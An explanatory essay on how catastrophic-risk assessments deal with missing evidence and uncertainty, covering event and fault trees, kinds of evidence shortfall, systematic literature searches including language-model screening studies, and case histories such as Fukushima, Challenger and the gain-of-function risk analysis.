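# How catastrophic-risk assessments handle missing evidence and uncertainty about advanced technologies

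## What a risk assessment does and three ways its evidence falls short

A catastrophic-risk assessment estimates how likely a technology is to cause very large harm, usually before any such harm has happened. Governments and companies have ordered such assessments for nuclear reactors, particle colliders, gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities) and advanced AI systems. The assessors are mostly scientists and engineers, and their assessment is one input for the people who decide whether the reactor or experiment goes ahead.

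Much of the field still uses the definition of risk in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios (*s*), each with its probability (*p*) and damage (*x*), and the risk is the whole set of triplets, {(*s*, *p*, *x*)}. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death both give one expected death, but few people would want a government to regard them as equal.

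In risk assessment, a hazard is a source of danger, such as the ocean. Risk also depends on the chance that the danger reaches somebody, which is high in a rowboat and low aboard a liner. The pathway is the chain of events that leads from the hazard to the harm, and severity is the size of that harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that much published work on AI leaves out the pathway. Developers measure what a model can do and often stop there, but a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and by itself is weak evidence of how likely anyone is to be harmed.

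The decision about a risk comes after the analysis, and most writers want the two kept separate. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that the analysis should rest on facts alone and that the decision-maker's risk tolerance should be considered only afterwards. Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people accept one for the benefits that come with it, after comparing it with the other options. Analysis and decision are harder to separate in practice, since assessors choose which scenarios to list and when to stop looking for more.

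### An invented laboratory

Suppose a university proposes a laboratory for work on modified organisms. This example and its figures are invented. The laboratory would have three safeguards: a sealed cabinet for the work, a room with filtered exhaust air, and an emergency response that closes the building and isolates anyone exposed. The assessors are worried about an accident that starts when a container breaks.

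An event tree is a diagram of the successes and failures that could follow an initial failure, with a probability at each branch. The important path here is the one where everything fails.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Running frequency per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A container breaks | once in 10 years | 0.1 |
| The cabinet fails to hold the spill | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| The room fails to hold it | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |
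| The emergency response fails | 1 in 10 | 0.000001 |

So the assessors estimate one escape per million years of operation. To find the chance for a single branch, they may draw a fault tree, which works backward from an unwanted event to its causes. It joins the causes with AND gates (all must happen) and OR gates (any one is enough). For example, the room fails if the filter leaks OR the fan stops. If the chance of a leak is 0.006 and the chance of the fan stopping is 0.004, the room's chance of failure is about 0.01, the figure in the table. Analysts commonly use the two diagrams together, as in the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants.

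Multiplying these figures assumes that the room's 1 in 100 holds in the cases where the cabinet has already failed. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given* the first, a rule Paté-Cornell treats as essential to every such calculation. Suppose the fans of both run off one power supply. A power cut that disables the cabinet will then often disable the room as well. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. If the room fails in one in ten of the cases where the cabinet fails, the estimate rises tenfold, to one in a hundred thousand per year, though each safeguard may look as good as before when tested alone.

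### Why past frequencies seldom help

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can estimate the chance of a laboratory catastrophe this way. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that global catastrophes are very rare or unprecedented, which leaves little data and little chance to learn from past events. They add that humanity's past survival is no longer a reason to expect its future survival, because its technologies are new.

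A clean record gives some information about risk, but less than it seems to. Suppose a type of facility has run for fifty years without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in ten each year, the probability of such a record would be about half a per cent, so the record is strong evidence against a danger that large. But the probability would be 95 per cent if the annual chance were one in a thousand, and more than 99.99 per cent if it were one in a million. The record therefore does little to show which of these last two chances is correct, even though one is a thousand times the other.

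When direct evidence is lacking, assessors use indirect evidence. Paté-Cornell recalls that the designers of the first nuclear power plants drew on experience with American submarine reactors, which were similar but not identical. Near misses also help when people pay attention to them. Several preceded the 2010 blowout at BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, but the crew took the absence of a disaster so far as a reason for hope.

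### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

Risk assessments face two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the process is well understood. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a one in six chance, and the only uncertainty is which will come up. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are also uncertain. In the invented laboratory, uncertainty about whether the cabinet will hold on a given day is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether its failure rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 20 is epistemic.

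Whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatory depends on the modeller. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two also mix. In their example of wind load on a building, the wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from a limited record, so those statistics are uncertain too.

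The economist Frank Knight drew an older distinction, which raises the question of whether a numerical probability for a unique event means anything. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) separates estimates from probabilities that people can calculate from first principles, as with dice, or find by counting past cases, as with house fires. His example of an estimate is a manufacturer's judgment about whether to enlarge a factory, for which there are too few similar cases to tabulate. Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot, and the latter is still usually called "Knightian uncertainty". He did not think the division was sharp, because almost nothing is so unusual that no comparison is possible.

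Kaplan and Garrick take nearly the opposite view, that probability measures a state of knowledge and anyone can put a number on it by comparison. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of a thousand numbered coupons, and you can use the same scale for a horse race or a reactor. They write that when data are insufficient, there is nothing else to use but probability.

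The two positions are compatible, because Kaplan and Garrick show that an assessor can always state a number, while Knight's point is that equal numbers can have very unequal support. Someone who has counted fifty red and fifty black balls into an urn will bet at even odds, and so will someone who knows only that it contains both colours. Knight's manufacturer therefore estimates both the outcome and how far to trust that estimate, and acts on both judgements. The second is close to what risk researchers now call strength of knowledge, a judgement of how good the evidence behind a probability is. *Out of sight but still in mind* (Derbyshire and Aven, 2024) describes a risk as (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the consequences considered, Q is the measure of uncertainty, and K is the knowledge on which both depend.

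### The three shortfalls

That knowledge can be inadequate for an assessment in several ways. For example, the team assessing the laboratory might have taken the cabinet's 1 in 100 figure from the manufacturer's tests on new cabinets.

1. A **true gap** is a question that matters to the risk and that no existing evidence answers. Nobody has measured how these cabinets perform after ten years of use.
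2. **Unretrieved evidence** is information that exists but that the assessors did not find, could not get, or did not use or cite. A hospital has published failure records for the same type of air filter, and the team never looked.
3. **Understated uncertainty** is a stated range or confidence narrower than the evidence supports. The team reports a risk between one in two million and two in a million per year, although one manufacturer's test stands behind a crucial figure.

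A gap in the evidence is a true one if nothing that would settle the matter exists anywhere. If such evidence exists but the assessors don't have it, it is unretrieved. That suggests a poor search if they could have obtained it with the time, money and legal access they had; otherwise, the evidence was out of their reach. European product-liability law makes a similar distinction. A producer has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge when the product went into circulation did not allow the defect to be discovered. According to a commentary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), the law implicitly counts only knowledge that was accessible at the time.

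The last question, whether the stated range reflects the missing evidence, applies whatever the answers to the others. If a team admits a true gap and widens its range accordingly, it has not understated its uncertainty. But a team can still be overconfident even if it finds every relevant paper.

The closest published scheme is Derbyshire and Aven's, which builds on Donald Rumsfeld's "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". It includes "unknown knowns", things that somebody knows or has written down but the assessors do not know, and these make up a large part of unretrieved evidence. Their grid has no category for understated uncertainty, because it sorts knowledge, whereas overconfidence is a fault in what assessors claim. Their account of February 2020 shows why understated uncertainty needs a separate category. The British government decided against an immediate strict quarantine, influenced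 in part by an estimate of how many hospital patients would need intensive care. The estimate drew partly on Chinese data. Nobody yet knew the British proportion, so this was a true gap that no search could have filled. The avoidable mistake was to rely on the estimate as if it were firm, and data from Italy soon suggested that it was too low.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) makes these distinctions differently. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) defines uncertainty as every limitation in the knowledge available to assessors at the time, with the resources they have. This definition treats a question nobody has studied the same as a report nobody obtained. That is right for deciding how wide the range of estimates should be now, but less helpful for deciding what to do next.

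### Hard cases

**Secret data.** Suppose the cabinet's manufacturer holds confidential results on ageing seals. The assessors can't see the results, but this is not a true gap in the evidence, and repeating the tests would spend money on an answer that already exists. A better remedy is to give the assessors a right of access and have them use a wide range until they get it. Access would be less of a remedy for AI systems. Touzet and colleagues trace the uncertainty about these systems partly to outsiders' lack of access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and partly to training, which produces systems whose inner logic nobody designed. Access to the developers' files would address the first problem but only partly help with the second, because the developers can't fully explain the systems either.

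**A result known only in another discipline.** The hospital's filter records are public, but they appear in a building engineering journal that biosafety specialists do not read. This is unretrieved evidence, and fairly clearly the assessors' responsibility. One of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from histories of environmental and health hazards, is to identify and reduce obstacles to learning between disciplines.

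Scattered knowledge is a harder case. Derbyshire and Aven recount that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, some American agencies knew of plans that involved hijacking aircraft, and terrorists had already attacked the World Trade Center. No agency connected these facts, but the evidence existed, so the first question has to be about evidence rather than what anybody believed. Derbyshire and Aven also warn that such facts are far easier to connect in hindsight, when only one scenario is left.

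Evidence can be missing because **nobody thought to ask the question**. For example, the disinfectant used in the room might slowly weaken the cabinet's seals. This is a true gap if no one has ever tested for it, and unretrieved evidence if a maintenance log already shows the signs. The assessors cannot tell which, because they have not thought of the question. An outsider might think of it, or it might come up in a later inquiry.

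Kaplan and Garrick account for scenarios no one has imagined yet by adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. Benford and colleagues hold that unknown unknowns cannot go into the calculation. They ask assessors to report separately whatever they could not quantify, and to present the number as conditional on the assumptions made about it. For a new technology, the second approach looks safer. An "other" category has some basis when it draws on thousands of reactor-years of experience, but a new kind of laboratory has no such history, and the quiet-years calculation above shows that even fifty years without an event would settle little.

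Kaplan and Garrick also answer critics who distrust any finite list of scenarios by arguing that every alternative to building the reactor has unimagined scenarios too, so incompleteness cannot favour one option over another. That would follow only if the options were equally well understood, and the newer one is usually understood less well.

### Different remedies

Each shortfall needs its own remedy, and the wrong one wastes time or does harm. A true gap needs research, which may take longer than decision-makers can wait and may raise new questions. Derbyshire and Aven note that the coronavirus vaccines immediately brought new unknowns about side effects and about how many people would accept them. Unretrieved evidence needs a search, or access, and widening an estimate's range is no substitute for a library search that would take a week. Understated uncertainty needs a wider range or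 a better argument for the narrow one, and even a thorough search won't fix a range that somebody made too narrow to begin with.

It is dangerous to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, which summarizes the European Environment Agency's second collection of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, reports that people have often mistaken "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm" when the relevant research was not available. In most of the collection's cases, warnings existed but no preventive action followed. Decision-makers may be responsible for some of those failures, since they can ignore warnings that assessors pass on. Still, the pattern is a reason to search for existing evidence before commissioning new research. A search usually costs less than an experiment, and until assessors have searched, they have no grounds for calling anything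 a true gap in the evidence.

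## Finding the evidence that already exists

The best place to start a search is the event tree, because each branch is a question that somebody may already have answered. Canada's public health agency has worked this way since 2022. *Estimating public health risks of infectious disease events* (Anand, Tam and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency's assessors draw the steps from the source of an infection to the event they fear, turn each step into a sub-question, and gather evidence for each one. The assessors also specify in advance the hazard, the people at risk and the period, so that a general worry about a haemorrhagic fever becomes a question about the chance that it enters Canada from a particular outbreak within four weeks.

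For the invented laboratory, the team can write one question for each safeguard. How often do containers break in laboratories that do similar work? How often do cabinets of this type leak, and at what age? The team also needs a question about the link between two branches of the tree. How often has a room failed when the cabinet had already failed? Few papers study this, and a team that writes questions only for separate safeguards will probably never look for the shared power supply.

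The assessors then write a protocol that sets the databases, search terms, inclusion criteria and appraisal method before anyone has seen a result. The protocol distinguishes a systematic review from an expert's reading list. Without it, an assessor who expects the filters to be safe can find a reason to leave out a study in which they failed.

One database is rarely enough. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* reports that, of 1,746 studies included in medical reviews, searches of MEDLINE found 79 per cent, Embase 86 per cent, and the two together 93 per cent. In the worst single review, the two together found only two-thirds. Medicine has unusually good databases, whereas much of the evidence on a technological hazard never appears in a journal. It is in the "grey literature" of inspection reports, incident logs, conference papers and court records,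 and assessors often have to write to somebody to get it.

Teams often check a search by seeing whether it returns papers they already know. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* used a list of 30 such articles and found 25 in one database and 29 across three. But the team had adjusted the search terms until the listed articles turned up, which inflates the score. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports recovering 145 of 146 known studies and warns that the test is not independent, because studies missed earlier had shaped the search terms. A team can avoid this problem by setting aside some of the known papers until the terms are final.

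Reviewers then screen the papers by reading titles and abstracts, discarding what is plainly irrelevant, and reading the rest in full. They usually keep anything doubtful, because they can reject an irrelevant paper in a few minutes at the next stage but seldom recover a relevant one they have discarded.

They then appraise what is left. The manufacturer's test on new cabinets, for instance, is poor evidence about old ones. The grade a study receives depends partly on the checklist used. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of psoriasis drugs whose team switched to a revised version of its checklist for bias. After the switch, 45 per cent of the trials changed category on one outcome and 60 per cent on another.

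Finally, the team records what it looked for and did not find, with the places, terms and dates of the search. Otherwise nobody can later tell a true gap from a weak search. In *PARIS*, Cruz et al. (2026) ran an automated review of research on AI-assisted reviewing and found no papers on removing duplicate records. Tools for that job exist, so they attributed the result to their queries. A team that knew the field less well might have reported a gap. Extra searches at the end can catch some of these errors. *Modular literature review* ran 29 and found four records that it would probably have missed, including one that a screener had rejected by mistake and one whose abstract left out the relevant outcomes.

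### Systematic, rapid and living reviews

A systematic review takes an average of 67 weeks from protocol registration to publication, according to Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. *Web-Based Software Tools for Systematic Literature Review in Medicine* puts the labour cost at more than $141,000 per review. Natarajan and colleagues cite an estimate that 23 per cent of reviews are out of date within two years of publication because they lack evidence that could change their conclusions.

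A rapid review takes planned shortcuts, such as searching fewer databases or using a single screener, and according to *Rapid Reviews* it normally finishes within six months. Marshall and colleagues measured how some of these shortcuts affect results. They took 2,512 reviews from Cochrane, the main international producer of medical reviews, and repeated each one's main calculation without the studies that a given shortcut would miss. Searching only PubMed, a free medical database, changed the estimated effect by 20 per cent or more, or lost all the studies, in about one review in ten. In an earlier survey, policymakers and guideline writers had said they would tolerate an error rate close to that. Searching only the previous five years was far worse, leaving nearly half the reviews with no studies. A date limit is especially unsuitable for catastrophic risks, because the events are rare and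 the last one may have been centuries ago.

A living review repeats its search and updates its findings as new studies appear. This suits a fast-moving subject, provided the team keeps going. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) found in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* that 13 of 25 such reviews had never been updated. The 16 reviews they checked in detail covered 118 studies, but another 119 were available. Review authors blamed lost funding, editorial delays, fading commitment and the burden of screening. By contrast, Natarajan and colleagues describe a Pan American Health Organization review of COVID-19 treatments that grew from 44 studies to 924 trials over 48 updates.

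| Type | Typical time or cost | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic | About 67 weeks; over $141,000 in labour | Studies that appear after the search |
| Rapid | Weeks to six months | Whatever the shortcut leaves out, such as old studies or small databases |
| Living | From 5 minutes to 32 hours of an author's time each month | Everything after the team stops updating |

An assessment with a deadline can use different types of review for different branches of the tree. A rapid review of every branch will usually show which few most affect the answer, and those deserve a full systematic review. Continuous updating makes sense for a branch where new results are still coming in and could change the decision.

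### A bibliography of existential-risk research

Many assessments need the same literature, so teams waste effort when each searches from scratch. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge built a shared bibliography of research on human extinction, the collapse of civilization and other global catastrophes. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes the bibliography's first ten months.

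They started with the keywords of an older bibliography, added terms to catch papers those had missed, and searched Scopus, a large database of academic journals. Volunteers then judged the titles and abstracts on a website. By August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, and at least one person had called 2,313 of them relevant. Among publications that two or more people had assessed and at least one had called relevant, average agreement was 56 per cent, or roughly one vote to exclude a paper for each vote to include it.

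Shackelford and colleagues used these judgements to train a neural network, which read the first 200 words of each abstract and estimated the chance that the publication was relevant. They tested it on a fifth of the labelled papers. The important measures are recall, the share of relevant papers that the system catches, and precision, the share of its catch that is relevant. A lower threshold raises recall and reduces precision:

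| Setting | Recall | Precision | Papers left to read, out of 2,758 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

At the first setting, people would skip more than half of the reading and miss about 4 per cent of the relevant papers. CSER's *Machine Learning*, a page on the bibliography's website, reports similar figures of 95 per cent recall and 21 per cent precision for another version of the model.

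The bibliography contains 96 per cent of the papers that the keyword search found and volunteers labelled relevant. Its share of all existential-risk research is unknown, because nobody has measured how much the keywords missed. Scopus, the only database that Shackelford and colleagues could search automatically, also omits many books, including Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*, one of the best known in the field.

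The inclusion rules also limit what a risk assessor can get from the bibliography. It includes papers on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone, but not papers on the geological traces of past impacts. The rules are reasonable for a bibliography of a research field, but an event tree gets many of its numbers from the kind of paper they exclude, which may have been written without extinction in mind. The laboratory's assessors, for example, would find discussions of engineered pandemics but nothing about air filters.

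### Language models as searchers and screeners

Researchers have been testing since at least 2023 whether large language models can take over more of this work. The models search poorly when judged by what experts cite. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven "deep research" agents, which search the literature and write it up by themselves, found 21 per cent of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. In a repeat with three newer agents, none found more than 25 per cent.

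That yardstick has its own faults. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) attributes a measurable part of the gap between human and machine lists to researchers' tendency to cite people in their own network. If the machine finds a relevant paper from outside the experts' network, the paper counts against it, even though it may be evidence the assessment lacks. Still, narrow citing could hardly explain why an agent misses three-quarters of the list. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three tools against a hand-made review of 102 articles on a weather pattern. It advises users to check where paywalls blocked the tool and whether older articles or whole publishers are missing.

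Screening results vary widely. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, gave 15 models a sample of papers from 24 published reviews, along with each review's inclusion criteria. The seven older models rejected an average of 49 per cent of the relevant papers, and the eight newer ones rejected 59 per cent because they were more selective. For example, 75 per cent of the papers that Claude Opus 4.7 accepted were relevant, but it accepted only 38 per cent of the relevant papers. The topic mattered more than the model, and the average share of relevant papers rejected ranged from zero in one review to 91 per cent in another. Stronger models have come out since, but these results are a reason not to assume that a stronger model rejects fewer relevant papers.

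Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, where a small model trained for one particular review reached 91 per cent recall. Natarajan and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4o, with refined prompts, kept every study that was eventually found eligible. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) reports lower recall, from 31 to 81 per cent for different models on a single review, and the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

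Human screeners also miss relevant papers. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how a lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and several models screened the same 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze. Of 316 records that later proved eligible, the lead reviewer kept 83 per cent, the assistants 82 per cent and GPT-5.4 83 per cent. The same model kept only 67 per cent when it received all the records at once instead of in smaller files. All these percentages are probably slightly too high, because nobody checked the full text of records that all the original screeners had rejected.

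Screening caught more of the relevant papers when two readers' results were combined and any paper that either had kept was retained. The two human screenings together caught 98 per cent, and the lead reviewer with GPT-5.4 caught 97 per cent. A model can therefore be useful as a second reader, after a trial on a sample from the assessment's own subject. The case for letting it reject papers alone is weaker, and the saving can be small. The lead reviewer screened all 1,131 records in just under 20 hours, a small expense compared with the cost of a reactor or a high-containment laboratory.

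### Estimating what a search has missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applied the method to literature searches.

Suppose one search for studies of filter failure finds 60 relevant studies, another finds 50, and 40 are in both. The second search therefore found 40 of the first search's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the relevant studies that exist, its 50 are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 75. With *M* and *n* for the two catches and *m* for the overlap, the estimate is

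*N* = *M* × *n* / *m* = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different studies, so about 5 are still missing. For small numbers, Spoor and colleagues prefer a corrected formula, (*M* + 1)(*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which also gives about 75 here. The upper end of its 95 per cent interval is about 81, so as many as 11 studies could be missing. In their own trial, they compared a database search of one diabetes journal with a search by hand, and estimated that both had missed 2 articles out of 160.

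The calculation assumes that a study's chance of turning up in one search is unrelated to its chance in the other. In practice, both searches tend to find the same famous papers in the same large databases and miss the same obscure ones. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose another 20 filter studies exist in building-engineering journals that neither search covers. The counts are still 60, 50 and 40, so the formula gives 75, but the true number is now 95.

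The error can be large. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions. The runs kept 261 and 262 of the eligible records, with 247 in common, so the formula predicts that both runs missed about one eligible record. They both missed 40. Two human screenings kept 262 and 260, with 212 in common, so the formula predicts that both missed 11, and the known number was 6. The formula was further off for the model because its second run largely repeated the first run's mistakes, whereas the human screeners made different ones.

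An estimate from two near-identical searches is therefore nearly worthless, however large the overlap. Pairing searches that work differently is better, such as a biosafety specialist's keyword search and an engineer's search through reference lists. Natarajan and colleagues report that when three groups searched separately for trials of long-COVID treatments, only about a quarter of the trials were found by all three. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* describes a test of using such estimates to decide when to stop searching. With similar searches, people following that rule would stop too early.

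### Fukushima and Challenger

Finding evidence doesn't help if people set it aside. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan to about 15 metres above sea level. The flood knocked out nearly all the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had planned for waves of about 6 metres.

Official investigations later established what people had known about the tsunami risk at Fukushima before the accident. In 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep-sea plate boundary off the coast. In 2008 TEPCO applied this scenario to the plant and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Geologists had also traced sand that a great tsunami left far inland in 869, and a calculation based on that event gave about 9 metres. TEPCO's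 managers asked a committee of civil engineers to study the matter further and built no new defences in the meantime. The company gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The commission appointed by Japan's parliament, whose chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster", found that both TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that water at the level of the plant's grounds could cause a total loss of power.

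TEPCO had some reason to doubt the forecast. No such earthquake was on record for the stretch of trench off Fukushima, and the research headquarters had rated its confidence in parts of the forecast as fairly low. But doubts about a 15-metre wave were not strong evidence that waves would stay below 6 metres. Japan's Supreme Court declined in 2022 to hold the state liable, partly because a sea wall designed for the calculated wave would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a wider front. However, TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight or put backup generators on higher ground.

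The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joint had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management withdrew it.

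The presidential commission under William Rogers, which reported that June, found that the managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75 °F, so temperature seemed to make no difference. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66 °F or warmer and on all four at 63 °F or colder. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. NASA already had the records of the undamaged flights, and including them would have taken a few minutes.

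The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Working engineers gave figures around 1 in 100. Management gave 1 in 100,000, which would mean one loss in almost 300 years of daily launches. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for improvements since then and still thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. Shuttles were eventually lost on two of 135 missions.

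In these cases, several failures of evidence happened together. The records of undamaged flights were unretrieved evidence, because the managers had them and did not use them. The managers heard the engineers' warning but discounted it. The officials who gave final approval for the launch never learned of the warning, so for them it was unretrieved too. TEPCO's managers discounted the 15.7-metre estimate, and the regulator did not have it until the final week.

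Discounting is harder to fix than a poor search, because assessors have to discount some evidence. The appraisal step exists for that purpose, and most alarming studies of most technologies are probably wrong. But assessors can record each item they set aside, their reason, and how much the estimate would change if the item were correct. They should also hold reassuring evidence to the same standard as alarming evidence. TEPCO wanted more proof before it would act on a 15-metre wave, while still relying on the lower figure. A written list would have made this double standard hard to overlook.

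### Confidential and classified evidence

The best evidence about a technology often belongs to the organisation that wants to build or run it. A library search would not have found TEPCO's calculation or NASA's joint inspections. The organisation may have honest reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding helping an attacker. Laboratories' accident records and AI developers' test results are often unavailable for similar reasons.

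Assessors can ask for access under a confidentiality agreement, or have a cleared specialist read the files and report on them. Anand and colleagues' assessors draw on unpublished reports and on experts with privileged information. Outside readers cannot check results based on such evidence. If a company chooses which files to show, the assessors may get a biased sample and still become more confident, so they need at least a list of the files that exist. If the owner refuses access, the assessment should keep its range wide and state what evidence was requested, who owns it and when the request was made.

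Classified evidence poses a further problem because people who hold different pieces may not be allowed to compare them, and so may miss a pattern that appears only when the pieces are combined. *Looking for a Straw in a Haystack* (Derbyshire and Aven, 2026) examines the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had thought about hijackings and about suicide attacks, but not about a suicide hijacking. The official inquiry wanted to centralize intelligence, but Derbyshire and Aven think that would make odd details easier to overlook. They propose networks that link assessors who see the problem differently. They also acknowledge that collecting the facts is not enough, since there are about 35 trillion ways to link ten facts in pairs.

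### Reviewing a thin literature

Some critics object that a systematic review makes a thin literature look more authoritative than it is. The method developed in medicine, where several trials often test the same drug, though even there the reviews that Marshall and colleagues studied combined a median of only four studies. A new technology may have one study or none. Screening 5,000 records and including three sounds rigorous, but the number screened reflects the effort put into the search, not the quality of the three studies. This appearance of rigor also makes it easier to mistake missing evidence for evidence of safety.

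The objection is right about how people read such reports, but dropping the review would make things worse. The assessors would still rely on three studies, chosen in a way nobody could inspect, and would not know whether a fourth existed. It would be better for the review to report, for each branch of the event tree, the number of studies, their quality and how closely their conditions match the real ones. For the laboratory, the entry for cabinets might list one manufacturer's test of new units and note that there is no evidence on units older than a year. The team should keep the three studies separate, because they measure different things and averaging them would hide these details. It should also list the branches that have no evidence, since for a new technology that list may be the most useful part of the review.

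## Dealing with questions that no existing evidence answers

A search may find no evidence for some branches of the event tree, but the assessors still have to write something there. They can do the missing research or ask somebody else to do it. They can also use surrogate data, meaning measurements of something similar from another field. They can give a bounding estimate, which is a figure they argue the risk does not exceed, or a relative estimate, which compares two risks without giving the size of either. Or they can state that the evidence supports no estimate. Many teams instead ask experts for a number, but the experts often use one of these same methods in their heads.

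How to handle a missing answer depends on whether it could change the decision. In the invented laboratory, nobody has measured how the cabinets perform after ten years. The team could assume the worst, that an old cabinet never holds a spill. The estimated frequency of an escape then rises a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand per year, provided the room still fails only once in a hundred times. If the university would accept that risk, it does not need to know how cabinets age. Otherwise, it has to have old cabinets tested or replace its cabinets before they reach ten years.

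### What a clean record can support

Operating records often contain no accidents of the kind being assessed, but they can still put an upper limit on the accident rate. Suppose laboratories of one type have run for a combined 300 facility-years without an escape. If the true chance of an escape were 1 per cent a year, the probability of such a record would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Higher rates would make the record even less likely, so assessors can reject them with 95 per cent confidence, but they cannot reject lower ones. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of accident-free years. By that rule, supporting a claim that the risk is below one in a million per year would take three million facility-years without an escape.

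The 1 per cent is an upper limit, not a best guess. Someone who initially thought every possible rate was equally likely would now expect about 0.3 per cent. Different initial assumptions would give a different answer, because 300 years without an event is not much evidence.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed an escape. If half of all escapes go unnoticed, the same record is consistent with an escape rate of 2 per cent a year. Pathogen laboratories do miss infections. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes routine blood tests that revealed past infections of unknown cause in laboratory workers. *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the National Academies' summary of a symposium, reports a warning by the biosafety consultant Barbara Johnson that a laboratory that says it has never had an infection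 may never have investigated or reported one.

### The assessment of gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of biomedical research, then hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the experiments' risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* puts the contract at $1.1 million.

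In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Gryphon's lead investigator, Casagrande (2016), describes calculating risk as the product of three estimates. Fault trees gave the chance of an infection outside containment, a model of how infections branch from person to person gave the chance that an outbreak would escape local control, and a larger epidemic model gave the consequences.

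Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but they could give only a relative measure because important data were missing. They stress that fairly simple research could have provided most of these data, but nobody had done it.

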